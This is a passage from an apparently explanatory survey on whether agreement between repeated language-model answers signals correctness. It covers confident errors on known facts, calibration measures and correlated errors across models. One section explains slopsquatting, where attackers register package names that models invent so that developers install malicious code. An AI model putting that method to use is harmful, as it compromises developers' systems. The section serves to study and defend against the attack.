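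Darshan and colleagues found that disagreement between samples detected scattered errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but repeated errors with only 0.34 to 0.55. They noted that the detector's score was almost the same quantity they had used to sort the errors into these groups. To test how much of the gap was circular, they kept the groups and switched to scores based on how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but repeated errors remained harder to detect for all four models on all three question sets.

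These new scores compare the same three responses, so they aren't fully independent of the sorting. A stricter test used a single run of each diffusion model and tracked its confidence as it filled in the answer. With LLaDA, repeated errors were still harder to detect, by 0.09 to 0.12. Dream showed the same pattern on all three collections, but the difference was statistically clear on only one. Some of the difficulty is therefore real, but this detector still reached 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors, so much of the sharp drop in agreement scores comes from how researchers select the errors.

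Detectors also differ in which confident errors they miss. *DECK* (2026) classifies hallucinations by whether the model repeats them and whether it assigns their tokens high probability. A detector based on agreement misses any repeated error, even one with low token probability, while one based on token probability misses high-probability errors, even if the samples disagree. Another language model can catch either kind if it has learned the fact, but not if it has learned the same misconception. All three approaches fail when the answer isn't available to any model but one still invents it confidently and repeatedly.

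Average scores can hide these failures. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged confident errors less often than answers in which the model expressed doubt. A test that counts "I'm not sure, but maybe Leeds" as a hallucination therefore overstates how well a detector finds errors that a reader would not notice. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, similarly conclude that detection techniques measure consistency rather than correctness.

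### Confident errors about things a model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact it normally gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, call such errors CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". They looked for these errors in versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 2 9B and 27B.

They first checked that the model knew the answer by asking each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They then added harmless text to the question and asked it again. In one version, the speaker had a big school project and wanted help with the tricky parts. In another, two students, Alice and Bob, were taking a general knowledge test, and the text included a few spelling mistakes.

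When the added text made the answer wrong, the researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and the semantic entropy of ten samples. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

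For example, the tuned Llama model normally answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride. After the text about the school project, it answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy near zero. The tuned Mistral model normally gave Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the same text it gave J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99.

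Other examples in the paper are less convincing. One model switched from "biodiversity" to "species richness" when asked what the number of species in an area is called, but "species richness" is the correct term. Another switched from June Lockhart to Molly Parker when asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, but Parker played her in the 2018 remake. The researchers used several filters to remove correct answers that didn't match the reference, but these examples suggest that some remained. The true share of confident errors may therefore be lower than reported.

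They also checked whether the confident errors were just noise. When certainty was measured by token probability, 18–36% of the questions that produced a confident error after at least one of the two texts did so after both. The overlap was only 3–13% for random sets of errors of the same size, but it was 10–29% for the least certain errors, so some of this stability is not specific to confident errors.

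Tuning made the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9. We would expect this if post-training concentrates probability on the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *HACK* by sorting hallucinations according to whether the model has the fact and whether it is certain of its answer. They had base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B answer each question six times. On TriviaQA, the models were right all six times on about 66% of questions, never right on about 30%, and sometimes right on only about 4%. On the harder Natural Questions, they were always right on 31–35% and never right on 60–64%.

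The researchers counted a question as known if the model always got it right. They then asked the known questions again with added text, such as a description of a shy speaker, an ordinary request for help or an instruction to be accurate. Between 3% and 14% of the known answers became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the type of addition. Llama normally said that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

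Between 9% and 43% of the errors caused by the more realistic additions were high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. For the base version of Mistral, the figure was 11% on TriviaQA using semantic entropy but 40% on Natural Questions using token probability. High-certainty errors are a smaller share of all the questions that the model can normally answer. For example, if 5% of those answers become wrong and 20% of the errors are high-certainty, a user will see a high-certainty error on 1% of those questions.

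The researchers used steering to check that they had sorted known and unknown facts correctly. They compared the model's typical internal activity when it gave wrong and right answers, then shifted its activity towards the pattern for right answers. Steering adds no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the fact. It corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions, compared with 5–7% on questions the model never got right.

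The difference supports sorting the errors into these two groups, but steering failed to correct most errors in either group. Some facts in the "unknown" group may be stored but hard to recall, as Calderon and colleagues found with much larger models. The researchers also caused these errors deliberately, so errors in ordinary use may have different triggers.

### Three causes that produce the same symptom

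A wrong answer that a model always repeats can have at least three causes:

| Cause | What the model has stored about the case | What might correct the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned falsehood | False information | Correcting the training text |
| Default answer | Nothing that it uses | Supplying or teaching the missing fact |
| Failure to use knowledge | The true fact | Changing the wording or context |

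Tan and colleagues did not investigate causes, so their counts may include all three. Wang and colleagues isolated defaults by using invented people in their experiments. In both of their studies, Simhi and colleagues focused on failures to use knowledge by testing whether the model could normally give the correct answer.

These causes can also combine. Failing to use a stored fact explains why the model misses the right answer, but not why it gives a particular wrong one. Rowling is the name most closely associated with Harry Potter, so the model may have defaulted to it even though it knew the publisher's name.

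Kim and colleagues propose sorting a model's errors by rewording the question. They tried 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five sampling settings. If any combination produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion and treated the knowledge as accessible. If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite way, for an arbitrary error that may disappear on the next attempt. Kim and colleagues would class such an error as a semantic illusion.

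The sorting became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases, which makes the test practical, but it counts even a single correct answer as knowledge. Among the semantic illusions, the typical question got a correct answer on only 17% of the paraphrases with a Gemma model and 13% with a Llama model. Some of these successes may be luck, since a guess that is right 5% of the time has a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent attempts. *HACK* requires six correct answers out of six, which guards against lucky guesses much better, though a default that the model gives reliably can still pass if it happens to be correct. The errors that no paraphrase corrects may include both learned falsehoods and defaults, since rewording a question does not supply a missing fact.

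A model that fails to use its knowledge doesn't always repeat the same wrong answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the point at which nine Qwen and Llama models, with up to 72 billion parameters, commit to an answer. In 16–47% of the hallucinated outputs, the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 at this point. If that probability carries through to the final answer, ten samples at temperature 1 will all miss the correct answer at most 11% of the time, so repeated sampling will usually reveal the error. The error is easier to miss at temperature 0.5. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 at temperature 1 and a single wrong answer has 0.8, ten samples at temperature 0.5 will all give the wrong answer 55% of the time.

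### Invented software packages that keep coming back

Repeated errors cause practical problems in programming. Much modern software relies on packages, ready-made code that developers install by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples and collected 2.23 million package recommendations. Almost 20% of these were for packages that didn't exist, with 205,474 different invented names among them.

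To test whether the invented names were random, they took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each ten more times. The original name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. It came back more than once for 58%, which includes the 43%, and exactly once for about 3%. Most invented names therefore came back either every time or not at all.

This sample favours stable names, because a name that a model produces every time is more likely to turn up in it. The 43% therefore estimates how often an invented name that someone has just seen will keep coming back, not the share of all possible invented names that are stable. The first figure is the one that matters to an attacker.

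An attacker can ask a model common programming questions, note the package names it invents, and upload malicious packages under those names. The registries let anyone upload a package for free and do not review first uploads. When a developer later asks a similar question, the model may recommend the same name, and installing the package can run the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

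The attack depends on repetition because the attacker and the developer must get the same name. If a model gives the same invented name in every answer to a common question, an attacker can find it with one query, and every developer who asks that question will see it. If the name appears once in 1,000 answers, the attacker needs about 1,000 queries to find it, and only about one developer in 1,000 will see it.

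Rerunning the prompt and checking that the package exists can both fail to expose a hallucinated package. The model may give the same name again, and the developer may take this as confirmation. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations* that checking for the package works only until an attacker registers it. After that, the check makes the malicious package look legitimate, and the attacker can add convincing documentation.

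Some of these errors look like failures to use knowledge the model has. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, three were right about more than 75% of the names they had produced, so they often had information that could have prevented the recommendation. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) also argues that a lack of package knowledge is not the whole explanation. In its example, Llama 3.1 8B recommended real and invented packages in the same answer about weather-forecasting tools.

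Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, suggests two other explanations but doesn't test them. The model may learn a wrong name from tutorials that call a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its modules, which would make the error a kind of learned falsehood. Or the model may extend a common naming pattern to a package that doesn't follow it, which would make the error a default.

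Churilov also repeated the original test in April 2026 with five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. In the original study, the best model's rate was also 3.6%, while commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. The best models had hardly improved, but DeepSeek, the only open model in the new test, did about as well as the commercial ones.

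The comparison is rough because the original study also asked models to list the packages they needed, while Churilov took names only from installation commands and code. Churilov also collected only one answer per prompt, so the new test does not show whether the 43% figure still holds. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models.

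In November 2026, Churilov checked whether anyone had registered the invented names. In about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names (roughly 1%) had become real packages. At least one contained malware, while others may have been harmless or defensive registrations. Churilov had accidentally left a list containing the 104 shared names online for most of that time, but only one of those was registered, so publishing them had no detectable effect. The models also suggested the names of at least 23 packages that had hosted malware and that the registries had since removed.

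## How closely does the agreement rate track accuracy?

Even if a detector misses repeated errors, the agreement rate could be a fair guide to accuracy over many questions. If the answers a model gives in 90% of its samples are right 90% of the time, a user can treat the agreement rate as the probability that an answer is right. Calibration is this match between agreement rate and accuracy, and researchers usually check it with a reliability diagram.

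### How to read a reliability diagram

To build a reliability diagram, we sample each question several times, take the most common answer, and record its agreement rate and whether it is right. We then sort the questions into bins by agreement rate and plot each bin's accuracy against its average agreement rate. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model is overconfident in that bin, because its accuracy is lower than its average agreement rate.

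Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions and ten samples per question:

| Agreement rate | Questions | Average agreement | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40% | 200 | 30% | 60 | 30% |
| 50–80% | 300 | 70% | 210 | 70% |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 480 | 96% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between accuracy and agreement, weighted by the number of questions in each bin:

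ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracyᵦ − agreementᵦ|

The calibration error in this example is zero, yet the top bin contains 20 wrong answers. Suppose 300 of the bin's questions got ten matching answers and 200 got nine. All 20 errors could be among the 300 unanimous answers, and they could all concern people born outside the country their surname suggests. On those 20 questions, the agreement rate would be 100% and the accuracy zero. The bin would still sit on the diagonal because the 200 answers with nine matches were all correct, so its average agreement rate and its accuracy would both be 96%.

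Narrower bins would show part of the problem, because accuracy would be 100% at nine matches and 93% at ten, and the ECE would rise to 0.04. But the diagram still wouldn't show which unanimous answers were wrong, or that the wrong ones had something in common.

A model can also be well calibrated without any information about the individual cases. Suppose 80% of the people with a certain surname were born in Sweden and the rest in Finland. A model with no information about any of them answers "Sweden" in 80% of its samples. That answer is right for 80% of these people, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If post-training or a low temperature then raises the probabilities to the power of 4, the model will answer "Sweden" 99.6% of the time, but that answer will still be right for only 80% of them.

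### Answer frequency on SimpleQA

The best-known measurement of this kind is in OpenAI's *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced SimpleQA, the benchmark on which Wang and colleagues later found that agreement rises with entity co-occurrence. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions that each have a single short answer, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The researchers asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1, and plotted the frequency of the most common answer against its accuracy.

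All four models were more accurate on answers they gave more often. In o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accuracy roughly equaled the frequency of the answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview were each better calibrated than their smaller versions.

Two features of the test affect how far we can rely on the curves. The researchers grouped answers by matching text, so "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" would count as different. This lowers the measured agreement and can make an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is. The selection of questions can have the opposite effect, because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from earlier OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This favours questions that similar models get wrong, so the same agreement rate might go with higher accuracy on ordinary questions.

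### Turning consistency into a confidence score

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared the agreement rate with two alternatives that also use the minority answers. The first divides the entropy of the answers by its maximum for that number of different answers, then subtracts the result from 1. The second is the share of the most common answer minus the share of the runner-up. If ten samples split 7/2/1, the agreement rate is 0.70, the entropy score is 0.27 and the difference is 0.50. All three reach their maximum when every sample matches.

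They tested the scores on nine sets of reasoning problems, with 40 samples per problem at temperature 0.4. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better. The agreement rate did best for most of the open models, while the other two scores had a slight advantage for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three to five samples were enough for a clear improvement, and the benefit levelled off at 15 to 20.

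With the agreement rate as the confidence score, the Brier score fell from 0.232 to 0.154 between the smallest and largest Llama models. It was worse for the tuned version of Mistral 7B (0.216) than for the base version (0.183). However, the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the largest Llama model's advantage may come partly from solving more problems.

### When calibration over meanings appears

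In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) investigated why agreement should match accuracy when developers do not train for it. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. Their more than 650 experiments covered open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and maths questions.

Base models were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Model size made no clear difference to calibration. A small model answers fewer questions correctly, but its answers also vary more across samples, so its agreement rate can still match its accuracy.

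Their explanation starts from the loss in pretraining. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite meaning but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on whether the favourite is right is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered the 70% to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already make such easy improvements. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no improvement of this type remains. The rest of their argument is partly conjecture.

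The model can make the correction only if it can predict, before writing the first word, how likely its answer is to have each possible meaning. Researchers tested this on grade-school maths by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted well.

This account suggests two ways to lose calibration. The first is training on rewards or preferences, which doesn't penalise overconfidence as pretraining does. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and one trained only to imitate example answers were better calibrated than one that was also trained on preferences. Tuned models in general were often overconfident. The second is written reasoning, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Base models that reasoned step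 by step on grade-school maths were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the samples gave other answers.

Lyu and colleagues had found the opposite effect, that explanations improved calibration. Much of the conflict may come from the choice of measure. Suppose a model answers directly with 40% agreement and is right 40% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.24. With reasoning, its agreement rises to 70% and it is always right. Its agreement is now 30 percentage points below its accuracy, but its Brier score improves to 0.09.

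Most systems in use today have been through reinforcement learning and reason before they answer, so the theory gives no grounds for expecting them to be calibrated. It doesn't rule out calibration either, and o1-preview was close to calibrated on SimpleQA.

### Measurements from 2026

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family. The participants drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The table gives the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions.

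| Model | Average agreement | Accuracy of most common answer | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed most often, but the model was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini, and nearly half of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The participants had written their own prompts and had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions and one prompt on 48 questions. In this test, both models got 48% right, and average agreement was 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-4.1 mini.

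Agreement still had a positive rank correlation with correctness for every model, prompt style and question set, including a set of competition maths problems, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was also useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers had converged used 60% fewer samples with no more errors.

Agreement probably tracks accuracy less closely on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, because there are only three wrong letters to choose from, so wrong answers match more often. Some of the agreement was also on the letter rather than the content of the option. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions with mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. If a model's most common answer changes with the order of the options, the model is not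 relying on stable knowledge of the content, even when its samples agree.

The GPT-4.1 models do not reason before answering unless told to. Ding also tested three Claude models that do, sampling ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of high-agreement answers were wrong. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but again the model with the highest agreement was not the most accurate.

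*Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the four reasoning models it tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna, were overconfident and gave answers that varied little. Rewording the question between samples, or asking the model how confident it was, rarely gave clearly better calibration than repeating the same question.

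### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Asking the model for its confidence is an alternative to repeated sampling that takes less compute. In the SimpleQA study, Wei and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it in all the models.

On reasoning problems, Lyu and colleagues found that the agreement rate predicted correctness clearly better than the model's stated confidence. GPT-4's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.119 with the agreement rate, 0.181 with a stated percentage and 0.154 with phrases such as "almost certain". The difference was smaller on GPQA, where Ding found that GPT-4.1 mini's agreement rate had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for its stated confidence. With 50 questions, the uncertainty was too large to tell which measure was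 better.

Newer models still overstate their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models routinely gave 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers in that range, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models did not always improve on older ones.

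An overconfident score can still rank answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates implied about 54 successes, but it settled only nine. Still, it settled 3 of the 8 conjectures it rated at 80–89% and only 2 of the 42 it rated at 50–59%, and the AUROC was 0.71. A user could sensibly have started with the highest-rated conjectures while ignoring the percentages. Similarly, agreement rates may help someone decide which answers to check first, even when 95% agreement doesn't mean 95% accuracy.

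Most users never ask for a percentage, so they see only how the answer is worded. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined that wording in five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked the models 142 factual questions in full and again with a crucial detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest.

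In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Most of these were plain statements or used mild qualifiers such as "likely", and very few were emphatic. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (25%) than when they were right (11%), but the wording separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 in tests by Farquhar and colleagues, though on different models and questions. Sadi and colleagues planned to measure consistency by repeating questions but didn't, and they took all answers at temperature 0, so their study doesn't show how many of the unhedged errors would have recurred in repeated samples.

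Another approach is to have a model judge its own output. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) examines whether ten leading models apply a concept the same way when they produce something and when they later evaluate it. For example, a model is inconsistent if it writes a haiku and then denies that the poem is a haiku. Across 491 concepts, the models differed substantially in consistency. In a clinical test based on mistakes that physicians had confirmed, the more consistent models were also more prone to mistakes.

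This is a different kind of consistency from the agreement rate. A model could give the same answer in every sample and then reject it when evaluating it, or give varied answers and accept them all. The result is a correlation across only ten models, so it can't show that consistency causes mistakes. But it suggests that a model's approval of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct when the same misunderstanding can affect both the answer and the evaluation.

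### How guessing changes the pool of answers

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes. For example, a model that answers 30% of a set of questions correctly, with 30% agreement on each, is perfectly calibrated, but 70% of its answers are wrong. It could have avoided those errors by declining to answer.

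Some models abstain much more often than others. On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o left 1% of the questions unanswered and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35%. Of the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining on 98%, and Claude did so on 51%.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the same ratio, which it calls the "hallucination rate", for current models on its AA-Omniscience test. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

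These differences alone can make agreement look like a good or a bad signal. In the earlier example, a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions and is unanimous on 540 of those. Suppose one such model guesses on 59% of the other 400 questions and another guesses on 4%. In both models, every guess is wrong and half of the guesses are unanimous. The first model gives 540 unanimous right answers and 118 unanimous wrong ones, so its unanimous answers are right 82% of the time. The second gives only 8 unanimous wrong answers, so its unanimous answers are right 98.5% of the time, even though its wrong answers are just as likely to be unanimous as the first model's.

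In practice, a model is unlikely to abstain at random. It may decline mostly when no answer stands out, which is when its samples would have scattered. Suppose 200 of the 400 guesses would have been unanimous and 200 scattered, and the model now declines 100 of the unanimous guesses and 190 of the scattered ones. Wrong answers fall from 400 to 110, but 100 of the 110 are unanimous, so an agreement check can catch only 9% of the remaining errors, compared with 50% before.

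Asking a model about events after its training data ends also shows how readily it guesses. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an exploratory post by an engineer, includes 16 attempts per model to answer such questions about the winning scores in sports finals. With web search off, Gemini 3 Flash gave a score in 69% of attempts, while GPT-5 mini never did.

### Which questions the curve hides

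A single curve averages over different kinds of questions. In the invented example above, the top bin had 500 questions, with 96% agreement and 96% accuracy. Suppose 400 of them are about well-documented people and 100 are about obscure ones, with average agreement of 96% in both groups. If the model is right on 99% of the first group and 84% of the second, it still gets 480 answers right, so the bin stays on the diagonal. But someone who asks only about obscure people would see a 16% error rate, four times the 4% that the curve suggests.

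The engineer's post describes a small test of four models. Each model gave the total playing time in one season of each of eight sports leagues, answering each question five times with web search on. The stability of the answers tracked their average accuracy closely, with an *R*² of 0.94. Part of this correlation arises because both measures are calculated from the same five answers. For example, if four answers are exactly right and the fifth is 30% too low, average accuracy falls to 94% and stability to about 86%. But the five results farthest from the trend all concerned the two leagues with the least coverage online, and in four of them the answers were more stable than they were accurate. In some cases, the model had repeatedly overestimated the number of games.

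Questions whose true answer differs from the typical one are even harder to see in a curve. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory to fail on TruthfulQA, because its questions target common misconceptions and so differ from typical training text. They also argue that a model should be calibrated on each of two groups of questions if it can tell which group a question belongs to. A model can easily tell trivia from maths, but without information about the individuals it can't tell people who were born in the country their surname suggests from people who weren't. Good calibration on these two groups combined therefore doesn't show that the model is calibrated on the people born elsewhere.

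The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated figures as current. If a chatbot always gives the English rule, most people who ask will get a correct and consistent answer, because most of them live in England. A person in Scotland will get the same answer just as consistently, even if the Scottish rule is different, and a reliability diagram based on the English rule will count that answer as correct.

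## Is agreement between different models better evidence?

Asking a chatbot again does not help if it always gives the English rule to users in Scotland. The user could instead ask a model from another company. If the second model makes different mistakes, agreement between the two should be stronger evidence that the answer is correct than agreement between two samples from one model.

Suppose five models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five will be right on 16.8% of questions and all five wrong on 0.24%, so a unanimous answer is right 98.6% of the time. If the five models instead always err on the same questions, they are always unanimous and still right only 70% of the time, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond one model's answer. Real models fall between these extremes, depending on their error correlation, which is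 the tendency of models to be wrong on the same questions or in the same way.

### The effective number of voters

Statisticians can express this correlation as a loss of voters. Score each model 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and suppose every pair of models has the same error correlation *r*. The average score of *n* models then has a variance 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be if the models were independent. A smaller group of independent models would have the same variance, and its size is

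*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This equals *n* when *r* = 0 and 1 when *r* = 1. As *n* grows, it approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.2, no number of models provides more evidence than five independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to model judges, which choose the better of two responses. The main panel had ten judges, made by using each of five small open models with two styles of prompt. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. By the formula, the ten judges were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. Adding ten more judges with the same correlation would raise this only to 4.1.

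Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. If two judges each err on 8% of pairs, they would both err on 0.6% of pairs if their errors were independent, but on 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

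The effective number measures how much independent information a panel contains, but it does not predict how accurate the panel's vote will be. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five weak ones, the panel had an effective number of 3.8, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three strong judges had an effective number of only 1.4 but reached 93.3%.

Agreement between different models is better evidence than agreement between repeated samples from one model, but different models' errors are still far from independent. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured error correlations on maths and science problems. The correlations averaged 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. Using these values in the formula, ten samples from one model are worth roughly 1.4 independent ones,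 and ten models from different families are worth roughly 1.9.

### Polling when nobody can check the answer

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, whose random-string control showed that models can agree on meaningless choices, also tested polling on real questions. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and drew 25 samples from each, for 125 votes per question. They compared five ways of choosing an answer:

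- the majority answer
- the answer with the highest stated confidence
- a vote weighted by stated confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular the models expected each answer to be
- the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the models predicted

The last rule comes from research on human crowds. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. Philadelphia gets 80% of the answers, less than the average prediction of 92%, so the rule rejects it. The rule works only if an informed minority expects the majority to be wrong.

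Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that no voting rule consistently beat a single sample. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, single samples were right 49–53% of the time and majority votes within one model 45–54%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The models' forecasts still correlated, so the models agreed to some extent without knowing the outcomes. Because no voting rule can extract information the models lack, these results are little guide to how well polling works when some models do know something.

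*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors in numerical forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with 0.1–0.3 between people. At 0.77, three models give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. If an error here means the forecast minus the outcome, part of the correlation is automatic, because the same outcome is subtracted from each forecast. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have identical errors, even if they have no bias in common.

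The other polling results are also hard to interpret. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points for the three sets with 100 questions and about 15 for the fourth, which had 35, so a real gain of five points could easily have gone unnoticed. On BoolQ, a set of factual yes-or-no questions, majority voting raised one model from 74% to 80% and left another at 70%.

Voting seemed to do great harm on a common-sense question set, where one model's accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. This could happen only if the model's samples were fairly evenly split on many of the questions it got wrong. But changing the temperature changed the models' most common answers on that set in just 1.5% of cases, which suggests that close splits were rare. A scoring problem may explain some of the fall.

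All the questions had two possible answers, so any two wrong answers to the same question had to match. In that respect this is the least favourable case for polling, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe it as the most favourable.

The paper reports conflicting results for the "surprisingly popular" rule on the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The main text reports 80% accuracy for the opposite rule, which implies about 20% for the rule itself, but an appendix reports large gains for the rule. The results for individual models, between 8% and 29%, fit the main text. The opposite rule's success may mean little, because the exam's compilers had screened out questions that leading models could answer, and when models get a yes-or-no question wrong, the opposite answer is correct.

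The ICML 2026 version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, still concludes that agreement is not proof, but suggests that agreement may be useful as a warning that a question needs checking. This warning would be noisy, since models also agree on the easy questions they get right.

### How often two models make the same mistake

A more direct approach is to count how often models that get the same question wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with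 13% for random choices.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, report an even higher figure. They tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions and found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They do not say exactly how they calculated this. If they took the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model failed would count as 100%, so the figure may overstate how often errors match.

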